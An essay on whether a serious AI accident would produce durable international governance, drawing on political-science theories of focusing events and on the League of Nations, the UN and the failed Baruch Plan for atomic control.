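# Would a serious AI accident produce durable international governance or only short-lived attention?

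## How disasters are supposed to change policy, and what counts as lasting change

International rules on dangerous technologies often date from a disaster. Governments agreed the first convention on safety at sea after the Titanic sank in 1912, and its successors still bind shipowners. Other disasters have led to few international rules. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, but no treaty of comparable reach on chemical plants followed. Interest in this difference has revived because many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy expect governments to do little about the most serious risks until something goes visibly wrong, and then to do a great deal.

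People who expect a serious AI accident to lead to international rules often call such an event a warning shot, meaning that it does limited harm, or none, but makes a much larger future danger visible to governments and the public. Whether they are right affects when advocates of international rules should act. If a survivable accident reliably brings governments together, advocates can wait for one. If accidents mostly produce a few months of speeches, waiting wastes years that negotiators could have used. An accident may also help only those who have prepared for it, in which case most of the work has to be done beforehand.

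Political scientists have argued about disasters and policy for more than fifty years, focusing mainly on American domestic politics. The four accounts relevant here all treat attention as scarce and brief, but they differ on what turns it into law.

### Alarm and its cost

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the oldest of the four, the issue-attention cycle. Downs thought that most American domestic problems pass through five stages, nearly always in the same order. In the first, the harm is often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups worry about it. In the second, a dramatic event brings "alarmed discovery" and a euphoric confidence that society can soon fix the problem. In the third, people learn how much money a solution would cost. They also learn what Downs considered the harder part, that many problems come from arrangements that benefit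 somebody, often millions of people. Cars make smog, for example, but drivers want to keep driving. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem, and some get bored. By then a newer problem has usually arrived. In the fifth, the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

People mostly remember Downs for saying that public attention fades, but his description of the last stage includes a more hopeful claim, that the institutions and programmes governments create during the alarm "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency from President Johnson's War on Poverty that was still running in 1972, although poverty had dropped out of the headlines.

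Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against the record of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which a federal organisation was started, closed or replaced, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they reported a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher in the years after the peak than in the years before it. So government interest subsided after the peak but stayed above its earlier level. Much of the later activity consisted of replacing one body with another. They admit that their measure is crude, since an office can change its name and parent department and keep doing the same work.

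Downs's own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, also did not last. Congress replaced it with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981, though some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children, continued elsewhere. "Persist" can therefore describe very different outcomes, including one in which an agency closes but some of its programmes survive.

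Peters and Hogwood also found a gap in the theory that matters a good deal for treaties. Downs never made clear whether people discover the cost before or after the government acts. If they discover it afterwards, an agency already exists, with staff, a budget and clients who will defend it. A national legislature can sometimes act quickly enough for that, but a treaty seldom takes effect in time. After states negotiate and sign a text, they wait, often for years, for it to enter into force, or become binding, which usually requires a set number of states to ratify it. People therefore discover the cost while ratification is still pending.

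For an accident, Downs's account implies that governments will keep most of what they build during the alarm and will rarely build later what they failed to build then. An international body would count against Downs if states created it years after the public had lost interest, without a second disaster, or if they founded it at the height of the alarm and closed it three years later. Peters and Hogwood also doubted whether the cycle applies to outside crises at all. Finding out what the Second World War cost, for example, did not make the public lose interest in it.

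Downs limited the theory to problems that hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves, or are no longer. An AI accident that harmed a small number of people through a product that many others liked and used would fit that description fairly well.

### Proposals that wait for a window

In his 1984 book on agenda-setting in the US Congress, John Kingdon paid less attention to the public and more to the people who draft policy. He interviewed people who worked on health care and transport. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarises the resulting model, in which three "streams" run largely independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that officials regard as problems. In the policy stream, specialists write, criticise and revise proposals, whether or not anyone in power has asked for them.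 The politics stream is the political climate, meaning who holds office and what they and their voters will tolerate.

Large change becomes possible when the streams meet. Kingdon calls this a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. A worsening statistic or a disaster can open one. A policy entrepreneur prepares a proposal in advance, which can take years, and pushes it when the window opens. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, point to Kingdon's phrase "softening up" as a reason to follow proposals over long periods, well before anyone votes on them.

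The USA Patriot Act shows how this works. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and according to Birkland, many, if not most, of its provisions had been on the American right's wish list for years. The official commission of inquiry started more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004, so Congress had acted well before anyone established what went wrong. In aviation security, too, the attacks produced few new ideas but gave specialists a chance to present old ones together.

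Kingdon's model implies that a disaster will produce little, however terrible it is, unless a proposal is ready. A large and lasting regime that officials designed from scratch after the event would therefore be strong evidence against the model. A proposal should count as ready only if its text spells out who must do what and it has a sponsor able to put it forward. Under a looser definition, almost no disaster could count against the model, because somebody can nearly always find an old memo that recommended something.

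### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for several things, including disasters, crises, symbols that suddenly catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland limited it to disasters and crises. In his usage, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn of at the same time and that draws attention to a policy problem.

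The definition requires the event to be sudden, so nobody can plan a campaign around it as they could around an election or a march. The event must also be rare because people get used to things, and Birkland suspects that events stop focusing attention once they become frequent. The harm must fall on an identifiable community, which can be a place or a group with a common interest. An air crash gets more attention than a much larger number of road deaths because the deaths all happen in one place. Finally, officials and the public must learn of the event at the same time, so those who would rather keep it quiet get no head start. An AI accident could fail to meet this last condition, because a developer may know about a failure long before any government does.

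Birkland's definition also includes events that only suggest future harm, following Kingdon's remark that a disaster can serve as a warning of something worse. This is the closest the older literature gets to a warning shot, though it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the definition, which relies heavily on visible damage. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, public outrage broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no visible damage and took place amid an already polarised debate, had less concrete results. If that contrast holds generally, a harmless warning shot is less likely than a catastrophe to change policy.

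Birkland's early work described a sequence in which an event brings out information about its causes, the range of plausible explanations narrows, and policymakers learn. In the 2019 paper, Birkland called this picture too mechanistic, mainly because it confused more attention with less ambiguity. Disasters can multiply explanations. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding. Congress passed harsher penalties and paid for school security, largely because it was able to do those things. Birkland adds that clarity might not even help, since compromise needs some room for each side to interpret the event in its own way.

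A large response can also miss the problem. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* examines how the United States reorganised emergency management after September 11. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had coped reasonably well, and little about the attacks suggested that the national disaster system needed rebuilding. Congress nonetheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, where, Birkland argues, the emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. The FBI and the CIA, which had more to do with preventing attacks, stayed outside the department. Birkland thinks the emergency agency was moved because it was politically weaker and less able to resist.

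Birkland's early work implies that visible, concentrated damage leads to more change than hidden or potential damage. The later work implies that the response depends more on what organised groups already wanted and what the responding institution can legally do than on what caused the disaster. Cases where governments waited for an inquiry and then adopted its remedies against the wishes of powerful groups would be evidence against the later view.

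### Friction and bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy barely changes for long periods, then shifts in rare, large bursts.

Baumgartner and Jones (2000), in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, explain the periods when policy barely changes by negative feedback, in which a push in one direction sets off a push the other way, as with a thermostat. Small circles of officials, legislators and interest groups run many policy areas out of public view. They share an idea of what the policy is for, the rules keep most other people out, and they can dismiss critics as uninformed.

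Positive feedback, where one change makes the next more likely, produces the bursts. First, people can attend to only a few sides of a question at once, so when discussion of nuclear power shifts from cheap electricity to radiation, they may reverse their judgement without having learned very much. Second, politicians watch each other because they don't want to spend a year on a bill that has no chance of passing. A disaster can change the result without changing any legislator's opinion, because each now expects the others to act. The same process could work between governments.

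The later versions of the theory put more weight on institutional friction, meaning the rules, vetoes and other burdens that make an organisation slow to act on new information. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones add cognitive friction, the unwillingness of powerful people to see that anything needs to change. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, argue that friction produces long standstills with occasional bursts. While an organisation fails to respond, the gap between its policy and the world widens, so when it finally acts it has to make a large change to catch up. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, state the general rule that the harder it is for a body to turn information into decisions, the more punctuated its policy will be.

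By that reasoning, treaty-making among nearly two hundred states, any of which can refuse to join, should be among the most punctuated kinds of policy. Long inaction after early warnings would then be weak evidence that nothing will ever happen. But when the pressure is too weak to overcome the friction, the result is gridlock. The theory has no threshold for how much pressure is enough, so anyone can explain either outcome after the fact by calling the pressure sufficient or insufficient.

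The theory still makes predictions that can be checked. Stored-up pressure should matter, so a modest accident after a decade of ignored warnings should move governments more than a worse one in a field with no such history. An international regime that grew by small, regular steps despite heavy friction would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Baumgartner and Jones agree with Downs about what remains after the burst. They think the institutions people design during a period of high attention may be its most important legacy, because the rules and biases stay in place after the public loses interest.

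### Does the size of the shock matter, or the proposal?

Suppose a chemical release kills thousands of people in a field where nobody has drafted an international rule, and a satellite collision kills nobody in a field where negotiators have had a finished text for ten years. If large shocks cause large changes, the chemical release should change policy more, and Birkland's early work, on the whole, suggests the same. Kingdon's model predicts more change after the satellite collision. Baumgartner and Jones would ask how many warnings each field had already ignored, and Downs would ask who has to pay for the rule and how soon they will find out.

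In real cases these factors are harder to separate, since big disasters also attract people with proposals, and fields with frequent accidents tend to have both deaths and draft policies. We therefore learn more from comparing cases than from studying any one. Hindsight can distort these comparisons. Birkland concedes that nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects have shown, which is why the formal definition covers only *potential* focusing events. If we call a policy window open only when a law passed, the window can't explain why the law passed. The fair procedure is to record what was true on the day of the disaster (the deaths, the damage, the drafts in circulation, the earlier warnings) and only then look at what governments did. The sample has to include disasters that led to no policy change. Birkland notes that scholars tend to study fields prone to disaster, and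 so may be picking their cases by the outcome.

A ready proposal is the easiest of these factors to check before a disaster, so Kingdon's account, if true, is the most useful of the four for planning.

All four accounts were first developed for the United States. Baumgartner and colleagues report similar bursts in the budgets of other democracies, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to America. The accounts may apply less well to relations between states. A theory could be right about Congress and still greatly overestimate the chance of international change, because no majority of states can vote a government into a treaty. The policy window also has to be open in several capitals at once, and the state with the most to lose from a rule is often the one whose agreement matters most.

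### Five tests of durability

The answer also depends on what should count as lasting change. Without a definition, people who expect an accident to bring governments together and people who doubt it can both cite the same summit as evidence, and neither group can be shown to be wrong.

Much of what governments do after a disaster is a symbolic response: a declaration, summit or pledge that acknowledges a problem but changes no one's obligations, budget or conduct. In domestic policy, rising government attention does make serious change more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore reject political scientists' earlier view that leaders often give a lot of attention to issues they intend to do nothing about. That view is more plausible for relations between states, because they give up almost nothing by signing a communiqué.

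A durable institution, by contrast, is an international arrangement that passes five tests:

1. Members observe its obligations. They have specific duties and they carry them out. A signature is not enough, and neither is a duty that most members ignore.
2. It has a standing body, a permanent organisation with its own staff and money, able to convene states and draft rules.
3. The states whose conduct creates the risk take part. A whaling treaty among landlocked countries would fail here, however faithfully they kept it. For the most capable AI systems, the test means the United States and China before anyone else.
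4. Somebody uses it. Inspectors make visits, governments send notifications, or states bring it their disputes when something is at stake.
5. It survives. Ten years after governments adopted it, the arrangement is still working, at its original strength or better. A successor that takes over the duties and the machinery counts as survival.

These tests measure whether an arrangement lasts and functions, not whether it was a good idea. The Department of Homeland Security's survival well past its first decade, for example, does not answer Birkland's complaint about it. Some of the tests also require judgement. Members may keep half of their promises, or a body may have too small a budget to do much, and a partial pass is then the accurate score.

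The tests can give different results for the same agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system running the cranes at a large port malfunctions and closes the port for a week. Within a year, forty governments adopt a convention on AI in ports. Every member must file an annual report on its systems, and all forty do. A secretariat of twenty-five people, with its own budget from members' dues, reads the reports and drafts technical rules. The convention meets the tests for obligations and for a standing body, and its founders could reasonably be pleased with it after the first year.

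But the two countries whose companies build nearly all of these systems never join. The convention also sets up an incident channel for governments to warn each other of serious accidents. When a second port fails in the fourth year, the officials involved phone people they already know instead of using the channel, and nobody asks the secretariat for anything. In the eighth year the members decide the dues are not worth paying and dissolve the convention. It passes the test for a standing body, because governments did create an organisation, but it fails on participation, use and survival.

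The survival test takes ten years, so as of December 2026 it cannot yet be applied to anything governments adopted after December 2016, including their agreements on advanced AI and the reforms that followed COVID-19. Those cases can be scored only on the other four tests. Participation can usually be judged first, sometimes on the day of signature, but it may not be possible to judge use fairly until the next accident.

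## The League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars

The two world wars did far more damage than the accidents that people in AI policy call warning shots. Governments founded a world organisation after each war, but the League of Nations, which began work in January 1920, had lost most of its authority by 1936, while the United Nations (UN) has existed since 1945. This suggests that even a very large shock doesn't reliably produce a lasting institution. The Second World War killed several times as many people as the First, so the size of the shock may explain part of the difference between the two organisations. It probably doesn't explain most of it, since most people in 1919 were already convinced that another such war would be a catastrophe.

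### A covenant drafted after the armistice

People had proposed a league well before 1919, as the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recounts in *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*. Former president Theodore Roosevelt called for a "League of Peace" in 1910, and William Howard Taft, also a former president, led a League to Enforce Peace from 1915. President Woodrow Wilson made an association of nations the last of his Fourteen Points, the war aims he announced in January 1918. When the fighting stopped that November, the proposal had a powerful sponsor and several private drafts, but the governments that would have to sign had not agreed on a text. They wrote the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, at the Paris peace conference in early 1919, while also arguing about borders and reparations, and made it the first part of the Treaty of Versailles.

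Article 10 of the Covenant committed members to protect each other's territory and independence against outside aggression. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the US Senate, feared that it would drag Americans into wars that Congress had not chosen. Only about a dozen senators opposed any league on principle. Lodge proposed fourteen reservations, including one that preserved Congress's power to declare war, and Britain and France indicated they would accept them, but Wilson refused. On November 19, 1919, the Senate rejected the treaty with the reservations by 55 votes to 39, and then rejected it without them by nearly the same margin. In March 1920 the version with reservations got a majority, 49 to 35, but fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

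Sixteen months after the armistice, the public had lost interest and was worrying about inflation, unemployment and radicals, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Legacy of World War I and the Versailles Treaty*. This looks a lot like Downs's cycle, with senators recognizing the burdens of Article 10 while ratification was still pending. But fading attention can't fully explain the treaty's defeat, because a majority of senators still voted for membership at the end. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that the treaty would probably have passed if Wilson had compromised.

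Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* recounts that the League's Council first met with an empty chair for the Americans. In 1921 the Senate approved a separate peace with Germany on condition that the United States take no part in any League body without an act of Congress allowing it.

### Manchuria and Ethiopia

The League had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council. Article 5 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations* required the agreement of every member present for most decisions of either body. People often blame this unanimity rule for the League's failure, and it did cause trouble after Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. China appealed to the League, and the next month thirteen members of the Council voted to set a deadline for Japan to withdraw. Japan voted against, so the resolution had no legal force. The Council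 then sent a commission of inquiry under the British politician Lord Lytton, which did not report until October 1932.

But the rule did not prevent the League from reaching a judgement. According to the State Department's notes to *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, a party to a dispute could not block the Assembly's findings on it. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a resolution against Japan over Japan's lone opposing vote. Members refused to recognise the regime Japan had set up in Manchuria and created a committee to follow events. They imposed no penalties, and a month later Japan announced that it was leaving the League.

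The League went further against Italy. In October 1935, four days after Italy invaded Ethiopia, Council members found that it had violated the Covenant, and most League members soon restricted trade with it. They did not restrict oil, partly because the United States was outside the League and American companies could have kept supplying it. Britain and France also hoped to keep Italy as a partner against Germany, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy occupied the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July. Italy gave notice of withdrawal in 1937 but kept paying its dues until the notice expired in 1939.

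In both crises, the League identified the aggressor, but its members would not make the sacrifices needed to stop it. A different voting rule would have saved time during the Manchurian crisis but would not have made anyone willing to fight Japan. American membership might have made an oil embargo possible but would not have guaranteed one, because the American public in the 1930s had little desire for foreign confrontations.

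### Planning the United Nations during the war

The Allies of the Second World War did not wait for it to end. They took the main decisions in this order:

| Date | Step | What governments agreed | The war at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | Atlantic Charter | The American and British leaders named a permanent system of general security as an aim | The United States was still neutral |
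| October 1943 | Moscow Declaration | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China called for a general international organisation | Germany still held most of Europe |
| July 1944 | Bretton Woods | Delegates of 44 countries drafted the charters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank | The Allies had landed in Normandy a month earlier |
| August to October 1944 | Dumbarton Oaks | The same four powers drafted the UN's main organs, including the Security Council | The Allies were retaking France and Belgium |
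| February 1945 | Yalta | The American, British and Soviet leaders settled how the Security Council would vote | Germany was three months from surrender |
| April to June 1945 | San Francisco | Fifty countries revised and signed the UN Charter | Germany surrendered during the conference, and Japan fought on until August |

The smaller countries at San Francisco won some real changes, including a larger role for the UN in economic and social matters, but the organs and the voting rule stayed largely as the great powers had drafted them. The delegates signed the Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so governments had to address the control of atomic energy separately.

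Planning for Bretton Woods had started even earlier. By 1942, John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury were working on rival plans for the post-war monetary system, and their governments bargained over these plans for two years before the conference met. Keynes and White are good examples of what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, and the three-week conference depended heavily on their earlier work.

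The US government also handled the Senate differently this time, putting senators from both parties on its delegation to San Francisco. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 on July 28, 1945, a month after the signing and while Americans were still fighting Japan. The vote came before a long peacetime debate could weaken voters' and senators' interest.

The League's failure helped prepare for the creation of the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that after Pearl Harbor, many Americans concluded that Wilson had been right. The UN's founders both started earlier and had a failed model to correct, which makes the two attempts harder to compare. We cannot tell from two cases how much each advantage helped.

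### The veto

The UN Charter gave the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), China, Britain and France permanent seats on the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise force. A resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members (originally seven of eleven), and any permanent member can veto it unless the matter is procedural. The League's unanimity rule had given every member a veto, which the Charter limited to these five.

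The UN Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council more protection than the League had given Japan. A permanent member must abstain on proposals for the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it can still veto sanctions or the use of force against itself. At San Francisco, smaller countries objected that the Council would be powerless against the states most able to start a large war. The great powers replied that without the veto there would be no organisation, and Senator Tom Connally of Texas tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates to make the point.

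They were probably right. No permanent member has ever left the UN, whereas Japan left the League a month after the Assembly ruled against it. The Soviet Union did boycott the Security Council in 1950, in protest at the exclusion of communist China. Because no Soviet delegate was there to cast a veto, the Council was able to authorise the defence of South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned that August, and the Soviet Union did not boycott the Council again.

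Because permanent members can veto resolutions, the Security Council can rarely act when one of them or a close partner is involved. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that vetoes have in recent years stopped several resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza and efforts to end the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. Since 2022 the General Assembly, where every member has a seat, has had to meet within ten working days of each veto to debate it, but it cannot overturn the veto through this debate.

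For AI, the same choice would arise over any body that could order a company or a government to stop a training run. The United States and China would be unlikely to join unless they could block orders against themselves, but a body that let them do so would be weakest in the cases that worry people most.

### Why a dominant winner might accept limits

The United States came out of the Second World War with more power relative to its rivals than the winner of any earlier great war, yet it built institutions that limited how it could use that power. In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) tried to explain why.

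In Ikenberry's account, a great war destroys the old rules and leaves the winner with a windfall of power. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build an order they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner makes its restraint believable by joining institutions that limit how it may use its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves to rules that favour the winner and should still favour it after its lead has shrunk. The winner gives up some immediate gains but avoids having to force everyone to comply. Weaker states can accept losing an argument within the institutions because the losses are limited and they may win the next one.

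According to Ikenberry, this bargain is easier when the winner is much more powerful than the other states and when the states involved are democracies. A large gap in power gives the winner more to offer and the others more to fear. Foreign governments can see how a democracy makes decisions and try to influence them, and its commitments are harder to reverse than those of a single ruler. Britain tried a similar bargain after the Napoleonic wars, but the settlement of 1815 depended partly on the Russian tsar's personal and erratic foreign policy. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919 and failed for largely accidental reasons, including Wilson's stubbornness. By 1945 the gap in power was much larger and the Western partners were democracies.

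*Pushing Restraint*, a review of Ikenberry's book in The National Interest, argues that he puts too much weight on institutions and too little on circumstances. In 1919, for example, the United States demobilised so fast that its military power dissolved before the peace talks had got very far. If so, Wilson had less to bargain with than Ikenberry's theory assumes, and the League's failure owed less to personality.

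The theory also explains less about the UN than it first appears to, because Ikenberry wants to explain why relations among the industrial democracies lasted. Those relations rested on NATO, the IMF and similar bodies as well as on the UN. The Soviet Union was never part of that bargain; it joined the UN with a veto but stayed out of the IMF.

Realists, who think that power largely determines what states do, give a simpler account. Mearsheimer argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that great powers set up institutions to serve their own interests, so institutions reflect the balance of power and have almost no effect of their own. On this view, American troops and the Soviet threat kept Western Europe together during the Cold War, and NATO only reflected those conditions.

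Keohane and Martin (1995) ask why major governments would put resources into institutions that achieve nothing. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and that ideology blinds them. John Ruggie points out that American officials after 1945 pursued institutional aims for the UN, NATO and European unification against the realists of their day. This is good evidence that officials believed institutions mattered, though they may have been wrong.

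We can separate the two accounts by looking at times when the conditions that produced the institutions had changed, such as the end of the Cold War. Many realists expected NATO to weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed, but about a decade later, when Ikenberry wrote, it had not. The behaviour of the United States since 2025 fits the realist account better. The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and has withdrawn from the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, as the Associated Press reported in *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). The leading state decided the bargain was no longer worth keeping, and the commitments that were supposed to be hard to reverse did not stop it from acting on that decision.

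The rules still had some effect. Under the Charter, a country that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The United States paid $827 million in September 2026, enough to avoid losing its vote, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN in *США погасили частину боргу перед ООН, щоб не втратити право голосу* (2026). The institutions' own effect was small compared with that of a change of government in Washington.

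### What an accident would leave in place

A peacetime AI accident would supply few of the conditions that helped the UN's founders in 1945. For one, it would leave no defeated countries. Germany's ratification of the Treaty of Versailles bound it to the League's Covenant seven years before the League admitted it, and in 1945 the Allies occupied Germany and Japan and could dictate terms. After an AI accident, a government that dislikes a proposed rule can refuse it.

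Unlike a world war, an AI accident will probably leave the same country in the lead, and if one of that country's own companies caused the accident, the country will have less standing to write rules for others. War also wrecks industries and removes governments, and with them many of the interests that would have resisted change. After an accident, most of the companies, ministries and military programmes that opposed regulation will still exist and have the same reasons to oppose it.

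Planners also had time to draft new institutions during the world wars. Nearly four years passed between the Atlantic Charter and the San Francisco Conference, and the sense of emergency lasted throughout. Allied officials were used to working together by then because they were fighting on the same side. Most accidents are over in days or weeks, so as much drafting on AI would have to happen before the accident, among governments that regard each other as competitors.

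These conditions were not sufficient, since the peacemakers of 1919 also had defeated opponents and overturned interests. They may not be necessary for smaller tasks either. An agreement to report serious AI failures, for example, would require far less from governments than rebuilding the world's security and monetary arrangements did. Part of Ikenberry's bargain could also work without a war. A country with a large lead in AI might accept limits now so that its rivals will be bound by them when they catch up, but only if it believed that its lead was temporary and that its rivals would comply.

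### The five tests

The League passes the test for a standing body because it had a permanent secretariat and its own budget. It fails on participation because the United States never joined, the Soviet Union was a member only from 1934 to 1939, and Germany and Japan both gave notice of withdrawal in 1933. Members did use the League, which settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands in 1921 and stopped a border war between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925. It passes on compliance only partially at best, because members observed their obligations when the offender was a small state but mostly did not when it was a great power.

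The League passes a ten-year test of survival. In 1930, ten years after it started work, it was stronger than at its founding, with more members and with Germany on the Council. But it failed at its main task within the next decade, and ten years is too short to judge an institution meant to prevent something rare. When the members dissolved the League in April 1946, the UN took over its buildings and some of its work. The peace treaty that created the League also created the International Labour Organization to set standards for working conditions, and that organization still exists.

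The IMF and the World Bank do better. Both have staff and money, and the main Western trading countries took part from the beginning. Members borrowed little from the IMF in its first decade and heavily later. Their obligations were less durable. IMF members had promised to keep their exchange rates fixed within narrow limits, but most large economies abandoned this in the early 1970s, after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. The IMF survived by finding other work, mainly lending to countries in financial trouble.

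The UN passes the test of survival, having grown from 51 members to 76 by the end of 1955 and to 193 today. It also passes on participation, though the People's Republic of China did not hold China's seat until 1971. It only partly passes on obligations. Most members comply with most of the Charter most of the time, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the Charter's central rule against taking territory by force, and Russia's veto prevented the Security Council from acting.

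Members are also bound to pay their dues. The United States owed the UN $4.26 billion at the end of September 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). That is more than the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget for the year, although over two-thirds of the debt is for peacekeeping. Part of the debt predates the current administration, because in 1994 Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs below the rate the UN charges. The United States is also leaving more than 30 UN bodies, according to the report.

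The UN still exists, but it is shrinking. The Secretariat has cut 3,116 posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026), and Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that savings cannot make up for members who pay late. In June the General Assembly did overhaul a rule that had required the UN to return unspent funds to members even if members had never paid that money in, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). An AI agency housed in the UN would still need a more reliable source of money.

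Governments still bring their disputes to the UN, so it passes the test for use, but the Security Council increasingly fails to decide them. On October 30, 2026, Russia vetoed an American resolution on Western Sahara. A Russian proposal to extend the peacekeeping mission there for a year then got only three votes, Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years, because the Council could not agree on a text. By early December, the Council had also held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor to Secretary-General Guterres, whose term ends on December 31, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

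## Atomic weapons: the failed Baruch Plan and the treaties after the Cuban missile crisis

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Governments began trying to bring the technology under international control within months, but by the end of 1946 they had failed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 killed very few people, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements within ten months. Competition over AI resembles the atomic case more than it resembles the founding of the UN, because the two governments were rivals racing for a technology that might decide a war, and neither could dictate terms to the other.

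### A detailed plan within eight months

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on the subject. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet diplomats insisted on one change, which was that the commission would answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

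The American proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail, because uranium mines and processing plants can supply both power stations and bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what each owner intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Inspection would then be much easier, because operating any such plant under national control would itself be a violation.

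The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. It would also do its own weapons research, because the consultants believed that an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a new threat (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, sponsored by the US government and finished in March 1946, easily counts as a ready proposal in Kingdon's sense. But adopting it required a policy window in Moscow as well as in Washington.

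### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added penalties, which the consultants had avoided discussing because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

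The order of concessions was also a problem. In his speech to the UN commission on June 14, 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. A survey of the world's uranium would come near the beginning. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, both unknown to the Americans. He said Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States had decided whether to go ahead with the plan.

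Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would then discuss how to enforce the ban. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would thus have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

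Neither government moved far from these positions. On December 31, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Whether a better offer would have worked

The veto got most of the attention at the time but probably mattered little. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if a great power had broken the agreement, the others could only have threatened war, which they could have done under any voting rules. They think several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. The most general was a conflict between transparency and security. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to so much foreign intelligence gathering that Stalin would have seen it as a mortal danger.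 AI has a version of this problem, since inspectors who saw enough of a laboratory to rule out a secret training run might also learn how to copy the model.

Soviet records mostly suggest that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Papers from his archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. But he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides much the same in 1946. A more generous American offer might have tested Stalin's intentions, but it probably would not have changed them.

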